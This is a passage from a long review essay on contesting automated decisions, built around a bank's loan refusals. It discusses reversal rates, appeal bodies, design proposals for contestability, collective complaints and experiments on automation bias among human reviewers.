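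Returning residents may just be more likely to complain. Dai and colleagues handle this by assuming a limit on how much reporting rates differ. If a group files at most *b* times as many reports per harmful decision as the population as a whole, and is overrepresented among reports by a factor of *β*, then it suffers harm at at least *β*/*b* times the average rate. If *b* is 1.5, the bank's refusals of returning residents would be wrong at least 2.5 times as often as its refusals in general. However, the bank cannot work out the right value of *b* from its appeals alone, for the same reason it cannot work out *a*₁ and *a*₀.

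Three appeals could also be a coincidence. If returning residents appealed at the same rate as everyone else, they would account for three or more of 20 appeals about 4% of the time, and a bank that checked 50 groups of this size could expect about two false alarms. The method therefore corrects for the number of groups, and it lets the bank test again as new complaints arrive. On mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data first used to find them. A bank that did not record who had lived abroad could not use the method for that group, because it could not calculate the group's share of refusals.

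A single appeal may be enough to find the other people affected by a misapplied rule. Once one applicant has shown that the software skipped her closed account, the bank can search its files for every refused applicant with a closed account and recalculate their scores, whether or not they appealed. Automation helps here, because a bank could not search for every file that a tired loan officer had misread. Misfit cases are harder to trace because the relevant fact is usually missing from the files. After approving the returning applicant, the bank might have to write to other people with short records and ask where they lived before.

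### What an organisation needs in order to learn

Mashaw argued in a 1973 report and a 1974 article on American welfare programmes, recounted by Marcus and colleagues, that agencies should not rely on claimants to find their mistakes. He held that hearings and appeals were "inadequate to produce fairness in social welfare claims adjudication" because they depended on a claimant who was assertive, knew the programme and could present evidence well, or had help from someone who could. He wanted due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, to include a "management side", in which an agency would set standards for accuracy, speed and fairness, audit its decisions continually, and respond to recurring failures with training, money or extra staff.

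Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision resembles this proposal, and both depend on an organisation being willing to look for its own errors. Appeals can still contribute to such a system if reviewers record their reasons, somebody collects the cases, and the findings reach someone with the power and incentive to change the rule.

A useful record would state which fact changed the outcome and whether the system had access to it. If 20 of the careful bank's 36 reversals mention foreign bank statements, the scoring team knows what to investigate. Someone also has to read the records as a group. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes pooling individual reports as a prerequisite for acting on them. If twelve officers each approve three returning residents a year, they may all see rare exceptions, but a colleague who reads all 36 files would see a flaw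 in the rule.

The Social Security Appeals Council seems to have managed much of this. In 1980 Mashaw criticised the agency for not returning errors directly to the judges who made them, which limited what the judges could learn. After electronic case files arrived, the Council began to analyse appeals systematically. Ray and Lubbers report that the results improved training and gave judges feedback on their decisions. The results also informed policy discussions by identifying where the federal courts interpreted the agency's rules differently. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Gerald Ray, Social Security Administration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Ray, who helped to lead the work, that people need feedback to become expert and start to diverge without it.

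Ray was describing his own achievement, so his account is probably favourable. Much of the improvement was that judges followed existing policy more closely. That is the right remedy when rules are misapplied, but it would make things worse for someone whom the policy itself misjudges. The policy discussions came closest to system change.

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, had skilled reviewers and a random audit and still failed to improve. From 1998 a team of attorneys checked a random sample of about 5% of its draft decisions and wrote to the judges about any legal errors so that they could correct them before issuing the decision. *Quality review of mass adjudication* describes the programme's goals as measuring accuracy and reducing reversals. Because the sample was random, the checked and unchecked decisions should have been alike in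 every other respect, so any difference in their later success would be due to the checking. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues found that the checked decisions fared no better than the rest when veterans appealed to the court above the Board.

The reviewers were too forgiving. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that the reviewers found defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court reversed or sent back three-quarters of them. The second figure is weaker evidence than the first because it is itself a reversal rate and covers only the decisions that veterans chose to appeal. The court may also send a decision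 back because the Board explained it badly, even if the result was right.

The researchers blame the Board's incentives. The Board used the programme to tell Congress that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate, and stricter reviewers would have lowered that figure. David Ames, who had run the quality review office before joining the study, said in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* that talented attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors. The Board was also under pressure to work faster, and its output rose by 62% between 2017 and 2018. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) later concluded that the Board still could not fully understand and address the causes of its most common errors.

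Ames and colleagues recommend combining outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and better internal management. For a bank, this could mean that the scoring team's managers do not choose the auditors or decide what counts as an error. The draft British guidance recommends that organisations monitor their own reversals, which leaves them with the same conflict of interest as the Board.

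### Conceding a case to keep the rule

An organisation may understand what an appeal implies about its system and still prefer to limit the consequences. Galanter's 1974 paper *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* explains why this can be a sensible strategy. It divides the parties to legal disputes into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who are involved in many similar cases. Someone injured in a car accident is a one-shotter who cares about her compensation. The insurance company is a repeat player that can afford to lose any single claim but cares about the rule that will govern the next thousand. It therefore settles the cases in which it expects an unfavourable ruling and fights those likely to produce a favourable one. Over time, the precedents tend to favour repeat players.

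The returning applicant is a one-shotter who wants only her own loan approved. If she threatens to challenge the domestic-records rule before a regulator, the bank can approve her loan the same afternoon. She then has no reason to continue, and no regulator considers the rule, which will misjudge another 40 returning residents next month. An agency can similarly avoid further review by accepting each defeat without appealing, as the Australian government did with tribunal rulings against Robodebt, its automated scheme for raising welfare debts.

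This is another reason to distrust reversal rates. A bank that concedes every awkward appeal will have a high reversal rate and may seem generous, or even eager to correct its mistakes, when it is conceding because that costs little and lets it keep its rule. If it also concedes appeals from people it had rightly refused, because a review costs more than the loan is worth, *r*₀ rises and the reversals no longer give a reliable minimum for its errors.

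Galanter offered his argument as conjecture. He noted that few lawsuits involve disagreement about what the rules are or should be, so a wish to protect the rules cannot be the main reason organisations settle. He also assumed that a settlement does not influence later cases, which is less true when claimants' lawyers share information. He had heard that car-accident lawyers treated past settlements almost as precedents. A consumer group could similarly collect the results of reviews and share them with refused borrowers, so that the other 37 returning residents would learn that three people in their position had won.

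## Designing automated systems so that people can contest them

A person with a good case can lose because the decision letter is vague, the appeal form is hard to find or the reviewer has only five minutes per file. An organisation decides all three when it designs its process, and contestability by design means making those choices with future challenges in mind. An appeal form alone is not enough, because the organisation must already have what it needs to review and change a decision. A bank cannot rerun a refusal if it has deleted the version of the model that produced it, and an officer cannot grant an exception if the software has no way to record one.

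### One refusal from notice to repair

Suppose the man whose income fell while he cared for a parent has now been back in a permanent job for five months. The bank's system counts any break in employment during the past two years as a risk and refuses him a loan.

A person who wants to contest a decision first needs *notice*. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics, which said people should know both that a decision exists and how to challenge it. Under Australian administrative law, which governs officials' decisions, best practice is also to warn a person of a likely adverse decision and let her respond first, as *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) explains. A bank could send a provisional refusal and wait a week, which would cost it little. Delay matters more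 to a courier who has lost her account, and Contestability's comment on the Colorado rules asks for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending.

The letter should then give *reasons specific to his case*. It might tell him that €400 more a month would have got him the loan. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, class this as help with "recourse", which means getting a better answer next time. To contest the refusal, he needs to know that the system counted a twelve-month break against him, because that reason might be wrong. One explanation rarely serves both purposes, because advice for next time concerns things people can change, such as income, while grounds for a challenge often concern things they can't, such as age or race.

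*Access to the evidence* lets him check that reason. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. An explanation of what would have changed the result exposes the mistake only if it mentions that ratio, whereas showing her the record always exposes it. The carer's record is accurate, so he needs another way to check, such as running his application again without the break. If the system then approves him, he knows to argue about how it treated the break.

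He also needs *a route to submit more evidence*, because rerunning the system won't show the bank why he stopped working. He sends proof of his parent's illness and his new contract. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call such material "overruling evidence", meaning facts outside the system's inputs that would reverse the decision if the system counted them. They prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided each prediction is the best one possible on the evidence available. Human reviewers don't meet that condition, so more evidence can still lead them to a worse decision.

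The file goes to a reviewer with authority. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), suggests assessing a person's part in a decision by authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The reviewer also needs to address the right question. Australian law distinguishes merits review, which covers whether a decision was right on the facts, law and policy, from judicial review, which covers only whether the process was lawful. A loan officer who checks only that the system followed the bank's policy is doing something closer to judicial review, which doesn't help when the policy doesn't fit the case.

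He should get a reasoned answer. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest is more than human intervention or a general objection to the result. On this view, the bank has to engage with his argument. If it refuses him again, it should explain why a break spent caring for a parent still predicts default once the person has a permanent job. If it doesn't explain this, he can raise that with an outside body.

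Finally, *a record* has to reach whoever maintains the system. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) recommends logging the state of the model, the inputs and the decision rules at the time of each decision, and using appeals as feedback on the whole process. The log lets the bank reproduce the refusal, and the officer's note adds that the break was for care and is over. Someone on the scoring team must then be responsible for deciding whether to change the rule, or the note will stay in the complaints department.

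Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, identifies five types of failure in a challenge, which roughly follow this sequence. A person may get no reasons, get reasons she cannot check, have evidence but nowhere to take it, reach a forum that has no standards for success, or win but get no correction. Stewart lists changes to the system among the remedies, but limits his own proposal to individual challenges. Even if the carer's challenge avoided all five failures, the system could still refuse the next carer.

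Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, people with access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. Among people with access, 94% of those with a detailed explanation won, as did 94% of those with none. Stewart warns against concluding that access causes success, since people with stronger cases are more likely to obtain it. His coding adds to this problem because, in borderline cases, he counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that probably have a good case already.

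### Proposals about procedure

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argued that human intervention should begin during a system's design and continue after it starts making decisions. At a minimum, affected people and third parties should be able to get a human to intervene in a particular decision. Almada also proposes that a representative sample of them help design the system. This could prevent the carer's problem if a participant had looked after a parent or thought of people who do. Alfrink and colleagues warn that a single round of consultation can turn into "participation theater".

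*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) compares procedures for contesting decisions on two scales: from precise rules to open-ended standards, and from procedure alone to procedure combined with substantive rights. Article 22 of the GDPR is an open-ended standard that is mostly procedural. It lets people contest automated decisions but doesn't specify how, or when they should win. The American law on disputed credit card charges combines precise rules with substantive rights, because it sets out both the steps and the kinds of billing error that a cardholder can have corrected.

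Precise steps would help the carer to act without a lawyer, but a substantive right could do more for other people. If the law barred lenders from holding a break taken to care for a relative against an applicant, his case would establish that the bank's rule was unlawful, and the bank could hardly settle with him and keep the rule. But legislators would have to foresee the situation of carers, a difficulty Aristotle identified in all general laws.

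Lyons and colleagues drew on administrative law for their list of questions for designers, such as who may challenge a decision and whether a second algorithm would just repeat the first one's answer. The lead author chose the features informally, based on her experience in government agencies. The paper acknowledges that the list is mainly about individual cases and that reviewing one decision may not reveal discrimination embedded in an algorithm. It considers audits or an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against public bodies) better suited to that task.

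Most respondents to the Australian consultation also wanted the procedures that already exist for human decisions, with a human reviewer, and few considered building a means of challenge into the system itself. Lyons and colleagues suggest that respondents may have preferred what they knew. They also note that universities and companies wrote most of the submissions, so these are weak evidence of what people who are refused loans want.

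Henin and Le Métayer, two French computer scientists, want organisations to justify decisions as well as explain them. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) summarise the difference in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*: an explanation describes how a system reached a decision, while a justification shows that the decision is appropriate under some norm outside the system. "You had a twelve-month break" explains why the bank refused the carer a loan. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to connect the break to a norm, such as lending only to people who are likely to repay. The carer could then accept the norm but dispute that the break makes him unlikely to repay. If he is right about carers in general, his argument challenges the rule as well as the decision on his loan. Henin and Le Métayer's tool, Algocate, uses such norms to generate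 evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues consider it difficult to use in practice because somebody must first write every norm in logical form and rank every argument by strength.

Alfrink and colleagues give the broadest account. Their systematic review of the research identified five features of a contestable system and six practices for the people who build and run it. The features are built-in safeguards, controls for correcting decisions, explanations, human review on request, and tools for outside scrutiny. The practices range from assessing likely harms before development to monitoring and independent oversight after launch. One safeguard is a second automated system, outside the organisation, that checks each decision and sends disagreements to a human, so nobody would have to complain. This system would be good at catching software that departs from the bank's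 policy, but if it had only the same data, it would refuse the carer too.

Yurrita and colleagues point out that this framework and the one drawn from the Australian submissions both lacked evidence from the people concerned. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked how they would respond if an Amsterdam system for detecting illegal holiday rentals had flagged them. The participants wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers to make sense of the decision. They also wanted support from the city and from others in the same position, and they wanted to know who was responsible. The city had never put the system into use, so the findings reflect what participants expected they would want in a dispute.

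### Proposals for testing a system or arguing with it

A more technical line of work tries to make the software itself respond to objections. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, use an example very close to the carer's. A lender's rules say, in effect:

1. Someone who is employed and has had no career breaks has continuous employment.
2. Someone with continuous employment gets the loan.
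3. Someone without it does not.

An applicant could object to the refusal alone, to the way rules 1 and 3 produced it, or to the rules in general. Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents such disputes as a network of arguments that attack or support one another, and uses a formal method to work out which arguments survive. Here, the argument that the applicant lacks continuous employment supports the refusal, and his argument that the break was for care and he has returned to work attacks it. The bank might reply that five months is too short, and the applicant could then point to his permanent contract. The refusal no longer stands if nothing defeats the applicant's argument.

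Leofante and colleagues then require "redress", which in their example means revising rule 1 to allow exceptions for training or parental leave. A successful objection therefore changes the rule for everyone, a step that most of the other proposals leave to the organisation. But one persuasive applicant could loosen a sound rule, so the bank would still have to check a proposed exception against other borrowers' records. Parts of the approach exist, such as an earlier tool that let users switch off individual neurons in a text classifier and retrain it, which reduced the classifier's bias. Leofante and colleagues say that combining such parts into a complete system will take considerable engineering.

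Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should persuade a lender by the lender's own standards. They show that popular explanation methods are weak sources of such evidence. For example, an explanation might indicate that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This odd result suggests that the model is wrong about somebody with a similar file, but not necessarily about the applicant herself.

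*Predictive multiplicity* is a third proposed ground for contesting a decision, besides overruling evidence and wrong data. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and other choices would have produced equally accurate models that give different results for particular people. If a bank trained 100 such models and 62 refused an applicant while 38 approved her, at least 38 of the models would be wrong, whichever answer is right. A bank with no reason to prefer its own model would have to accept at least a 38% chance that a model drawn at random from the set misjudges her. This is a strong argument for reviewing close cases, but it does little for the carer, because all 100 models use the same inputs and might all refuse him.

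Stewart proposes a right to question the system directly. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of her file to a test copy of the model and see how the result changed. In his hypothetical example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference, but would not have to hire her. Huang and Grote also want people to be able to ask their own questions, because an organisation that chooses which explanations to give can leave out the damaging ones.

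| Proposal | Individual correction or system change | Built and tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Almada: human intervention from design onwards | Both | No; a legal and theoretical argument |
| Kaminski and Urban: types of contestation procedure | Mainly individual; substantive rights can force system change | The procedures compared are in use, mostly outside AI |
| Lyons and colleagues: questions from administrative law | Individual, with audits or an ombudsman for systems | In use for human officials; a draft for algorithms |
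| Henin and Le Métayer: justification by norms | Both | A tool exists, but is hard to apply |
| Alfrink and colleagues: five features, six practices | Both | A later conceptual design, not a working system |
| Leofante and colleagues: computational argumentation | Both | Components only |
| Freiesleben and colleagues: three kinds of evidence | Individual | Mathematical proofs, no trial with applicants |
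| Huang and Grote: several questions, with a case worker | Individual | No |
| Stewart: 50 test queries | Individual | No |

### Cost, gaming and trade secrets

Reviews, test copies and old versions of models all cost money. In the Australian consultation, the software company Adobe warned that internal review could burden small businesses. Stewart replies that few people would use the right. Americans file about 8 million disputes a year over their credit records, equivalent to roughly 4% of consumers with credit, and each costs $5 to $10 to handle. He puts the cost of testing at a single-digit percentage of the cost of deploying a system. But he is extrapolating from simpler procedures, and a career break taken to care for someone takes longer to assess than a misrecorded debt. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds that one challenge can uncover systemic errors and save money in the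 long run, though only if the organisation acts on it. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that an organisation shouldn't automate a decision if it cannot afford to support challenges to it.

The number of queries needed for thorough testing also grows quickly. Huang and Grote point out that a system might reject a woman of colour, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing one characteristic at a time would miss the discrimination. With *k* characteristics there are 2^*k* − 1 combinations to try, so Stewart's 50 queries would cover all 31 combinations of five characteristics but not the 63 combinations of six.

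Applicants might use the answers to game the system by learning which false statement gets a loan. Stewart's limit on queries makes this harder, and for fraud detection he would allow testing only through licensed representatives. How much gaming matters depends on what people can fake. A bank can verify a salary or an employment contract, and an applicant who learns that the system penalises caring breaks can exploit this only if the bank accepts her work history without checking it. Organisations can also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the real system, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced audits and penalties.

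Trade secrets have blocked challenges to automated decisions. The Houston school district ended teachers' contracts using scores from a private company that would not release its code or method. Twelve teachers and their union persuaded a court that this denied them a meaningful chance to challenge the dismissals, as Lyons and colleagues recount. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) describes broad claims of secrecy as a frequent obstacle to outside scrutiny. Test queries avoid part of the problem because the applicant sees results, not code. But enough results can let someone reconstruct a model or infer other people's data, so Huang and Grote accept a limit on queries, even though each extra query improves a person's chance of finding what she needs. Alfrink and colleagues suggest showing the secret material to a trusted intermediary instead, a role similar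 to the one the CJEU gives courts and regulators.

### The burden on the person who complains

All these tools depend on somebody using them. The consulting firm KPMG's Future AI Forum told the Australian government that "the onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims". Better tools can even add to the work of contesting a decision. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. To make that argument, he has to know about vegan diets, anaemia and his own condition, and understand how they are related.

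Huang and Grote therefore propose case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge. They compare the person to a patient with an unexplained headache, who doesn't know which facts about her life are relevant until a good doctor asks. A case worker might ask the carer about gaps in his employment that he had not thought to mention. Stewart proposes a standard set of tests that would run automatically on request, with a report in plain language and publicly funded help for complex cases. The person would still have to ask, and only measures that work without a complaint, such as Almada's participatory design or an outside check on every decision, remove that burden. An organisation can neglect these measures if it regards its appeal process as sufficient. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, has accused governments of citing appeals in this way to resist reform.

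### Complaining as a group

Individual challenges are weakest against harms that only show up across many cases. The carer can see that the bank refused him, but not that it refuses most carers. Even if he wins, the others may not benefit. Verfassungsblog notes that court remedies generally concern individuals rather than groups. Lyons and colleagues cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, which continued after a tribunal had overturned individual debts.

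Several proposals would let people complain together. Submissions to the Australian consultation supported class actions, because algorithms often harm people as members of a group and sharing the cost makes a case affordable. Victoria's information commissioner also proposed letting people challenge an algorithm that might affect them in the future. Alfrink and colleagues suggest that groups should be able to obtain explanations together, and that organisations should publish individual appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position.

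For the bank, this could mean publishing anonymised summaries of its reviews and accepting a single complaint about a rule from a carers' association. The association would present 30 refusals and ask the bank to stop counting breaks for care against applicants. If the complaint succeeded, the bank would have to change the rule and reopen the files of everyone it had refused for that reason, including people who had not joined the complaint. Members could also pool their test queries. With a limit of 50 each, 30 members could run 1,500 tests, which would be enough to find discrimination that no member could find alone. It might also be enough to start copying the model, so a regulator might prefer to run the tests itself.

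People can complain collectively only if they know that others have the same problem. Couriers have unions and can compare notes, but people refused loans because they took breaks from work to care for someone may never meet, and a published summary helps them only if it mentions those breaks. An association also has its own priorities and may settle for an exception that suits most of its members. But it has the advantage of being what Galanter calls a repeat player. It will contest later refusals too, so it cares about the rule as much as the bank does.

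## Experiments with reviewers and with people who appeal

Even if a carers' association brings the bank 30 well-documented refusals, someone there has to read them and be willing to conclude that the system was wrong. Whether review removes more mistakes than it adds depends partly on how many wrong refusals that person overturns, and how many right ones. Experiments can measure both because the researchers often know the right answer. Other experiments measure how fair people subject to automated decisions find an appeal process. Those results need separate treatment because an applicant may feel fairly treated even when the process reaches the wrong decision in her case.

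### Professionals overseeing a biased system

Few experiments on human oversight use people who make such decisions for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were volunteers who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to send back. The professionals earned more if the person they hired had done more sums or if the person they lent to had returned more money.

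Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" one that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Its users could see how much each characteristic had counted, and the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, which is a clearer warning than most loan officers get.

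The warning did not protect the applicants. Professionals deciding alone favoured women over men. That preference disappeared when they used the fair system and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals followed both systems equally often.

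They did not follow either very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

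Advice that people mostly disregard can still reverse the direction of their bias, because a small shift can be enough. Suppose recruiters choose the woman in 52 of 100 mixed pairs when they decide alone, and in 47 when a system always recommends the man. They have rejected the system's advice in almost half the pairs, but it has still turned a slight preference for women into a slight preference for men. A court that judged human involvement by how often staff disagreed with the system would consider these recruiters highly independent.

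The experiment is a limited model of a bank or personnel department. The professionals compared short tables of characteristics and could not ask the applicants anything. Their pay also gave them a reason to accept discriminatory advice, because the generic system predicted performance better than the fair one (92% accuracy against 85% in the banking task). This incentive may be realistic, since 13 of the participants said in later interviews that they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override a system and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The Centre took up the request for feedback in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

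An American experiment found far more deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people recruited online screened résumés for a range of jobs, choosing three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally well qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI that advised participants to control its bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose the racial groups at about equal rates without advice or with neutral advice. When the advice favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting exercise meant to reveal unconscious associations.

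The two results conflict less than they seem to. Because the four candidates were equally good, the American participants lost nothing by following the advice, and no single choice was a mistake. The harm came from the pattern across many choices. A loan officer reviewing one refusal at a time would find such a pattern even harder to see.

### From "people defer" to "which people, and when"

Green and Chen, in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants would be arrested again or miss court before trial. Participants who saw a risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not tell how accurate the score was. The score also raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones.

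In 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received the same advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm. This comparison is a stricter test of automation bias than measuring whether people follow an algorithm at all. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it was attributed to the algorithm or the expert. Civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them careful.

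Newer research has focused on when automation bias occurs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts doing something close to their normal work. Where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants in earlier studies had no incentive to check the advice.

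That is a fair criticism of experiments with crowd workers, but it should not reassure a bank much. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had experience and a financial incentive, and the discriminatory system still influenced them. A loan officer with a long queue may also resemble a hurried crowd worker more than an expert in a study.

Expertise did not prevent errors in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) either. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first by themselves and then with advice from an AI system. The important distinction was whether the figure was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with advice, the experts' estimates crossed that threshold 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, a net increase of nine errors.

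The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 cases). This understates how persuasive bad advice was, because the 560 include every case in which the advice was good or the expert was already wrong. A better measure would divide the 38 by the number of times a correct expert received incorrect advice. Time pressure did not change the rate, but it moved the mistaken estimates further from the true figure. A bank that hurries its officers might therefore do damage that a count of their mistakes would not show.

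### When people do catch mistakes

Child welfare staff are the standard example of people who noticed that a system was wrong, and The Parliament Magazine cites them in an article that is otherwise pessimistic about human oversight. The best-documented case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers used a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even when overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. The fault was an accident, not a controlled experiment, but the decisions were real. Unlike most experimental participants, the workers also had information from outside the tool, including what the caller had told them.

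Practice with a system does not seem to be enough without such information. The same article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, cites a 2022 online experiment in which participants could neither identify nor improve incorrect recommendations. He concludes that the law should rely on human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in that particular use.

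The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many appeal processes also make overturning a decision more work than upholding it. If a loan officer can uphold a refusal with one click but has to write a page to overturn it, the extra work discourages him from finding mistakes. A bank could avoid this by requiring an equally full explanation for upholding a refusal.

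Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations of a system's output can make people rely on the system more, because they make its answer more convincing whether or not it is right. Explanations help when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task from scratch. For example, if the explanation is "The system found eight months of records", an officer can compare it with the applicant's bank statements in a minute. A chart of 40 weighted factors gives the officer little to check.

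The same research supports asking people to form their own judgement before they see the machine's. That may be harder in a review than in an experiment, because the officer who opens the returning applicant's file already knows that the system refused her. The bank could still hide the score and the reasons until he had read her evidence, which would at least stop him from reading it as a response to the system's reasons.

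Seeing the machine's answer first is not always harmful. A comparison of recruitment methods announced by the research group NERDS found that human recruiters' candidate lists were fairer by gender than an AI system's, and that more deliberation made them fairer. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the system's recommendations first and then searched for more candidates themselves. The extra search may explain the benefit, because it made recruiters look beyond the recommendations instead of just approving or rejecting them. However, the comparison measured gender balance, and a balanced list can still leave out the best candidates.

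Reviewers increasingly work with language models, which can summarise a file and draft a reply as well as produce a score. The evidence on how this affects reviewers is thinner. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on knowledge tasks in which people given fluent assistance felt they understood the material well when they had learned the least. An officer who read a model's fluent summary of the carer's letter might similarly feel that he knew the case, and miss that the summary had left out the new permanent contract. Having a second AI model check the first would not necessarily solve this, because models might over-rely on a tool much as people do. *Trusting the Tool* starts from that possibility in its study of language models that use another program's findings to look for security flaws.

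### What people think of appeals that they lose

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios used a large online experiment on content moderation to test whether a better appeal process makes an automated decision seem fairer to the person affected. Participants dealt with an unfavourable decision about a social media account and had one of several forms of appeal. None of the designs improved their view of the decision's fairness.

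People used their written appeals to defend their behaviour, supply context or question the platform's policies, and many asked for a human to look at the case. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and nothing a participant wrote could change the result. The experiment therefore shows that a well-designed form does little to console people who lose, but not how they would have felt if it had helped them win.

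People's judgments of fairness probably depend more on the outcome they get than on how the system is designed. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), a randomised survey, found that whether the algorithm had decided in people's favour affected their ratings more than being told that it was strongly biased against particular demographic groups. A bank could therefore raise its fairness ratings by lending to more of the people who complain, while its scoring continued to misjudge everyone else.

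Ratings can also change while the quality of the decision stays the same. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023), people rated the same assessments lower when they were presented as the work of an algorithm rather than a human. If that also applies to reviews, a human reviewer who always repeated the automated decision would make the process seem fairer without correcting any decisions.

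In a 2022 study of review procedures by Lyons and co-authors, people preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, and they considered human review with participation the fairest. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) investigated the preference for human reviewers in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*. They suspected that people want control over the process to improve their chances, and expect a human to be easier to influence than a machine. In an online study, participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Participants valued contact with the reviewer because it let them influence the outcome and make sure the reviewer understood them.

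This motive is reasonable, but acting on it can make decisions less accurate, because applicants who can't repay want to influence the officer as much as the returning applicant does. We can't tell from applicants' preferences whether an easily persuaded reviewer corrects more mistakes than he adds.

### Explanation, oversight and a right to contest

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested three safeguards together: an explanation, human oversight of the original decision, and a right to contest that decision. They told 267 people about Kim, whose bank had refused a loan for either a house or a holiday. Different participants read different versions, in which each safeguard was either present or absent.

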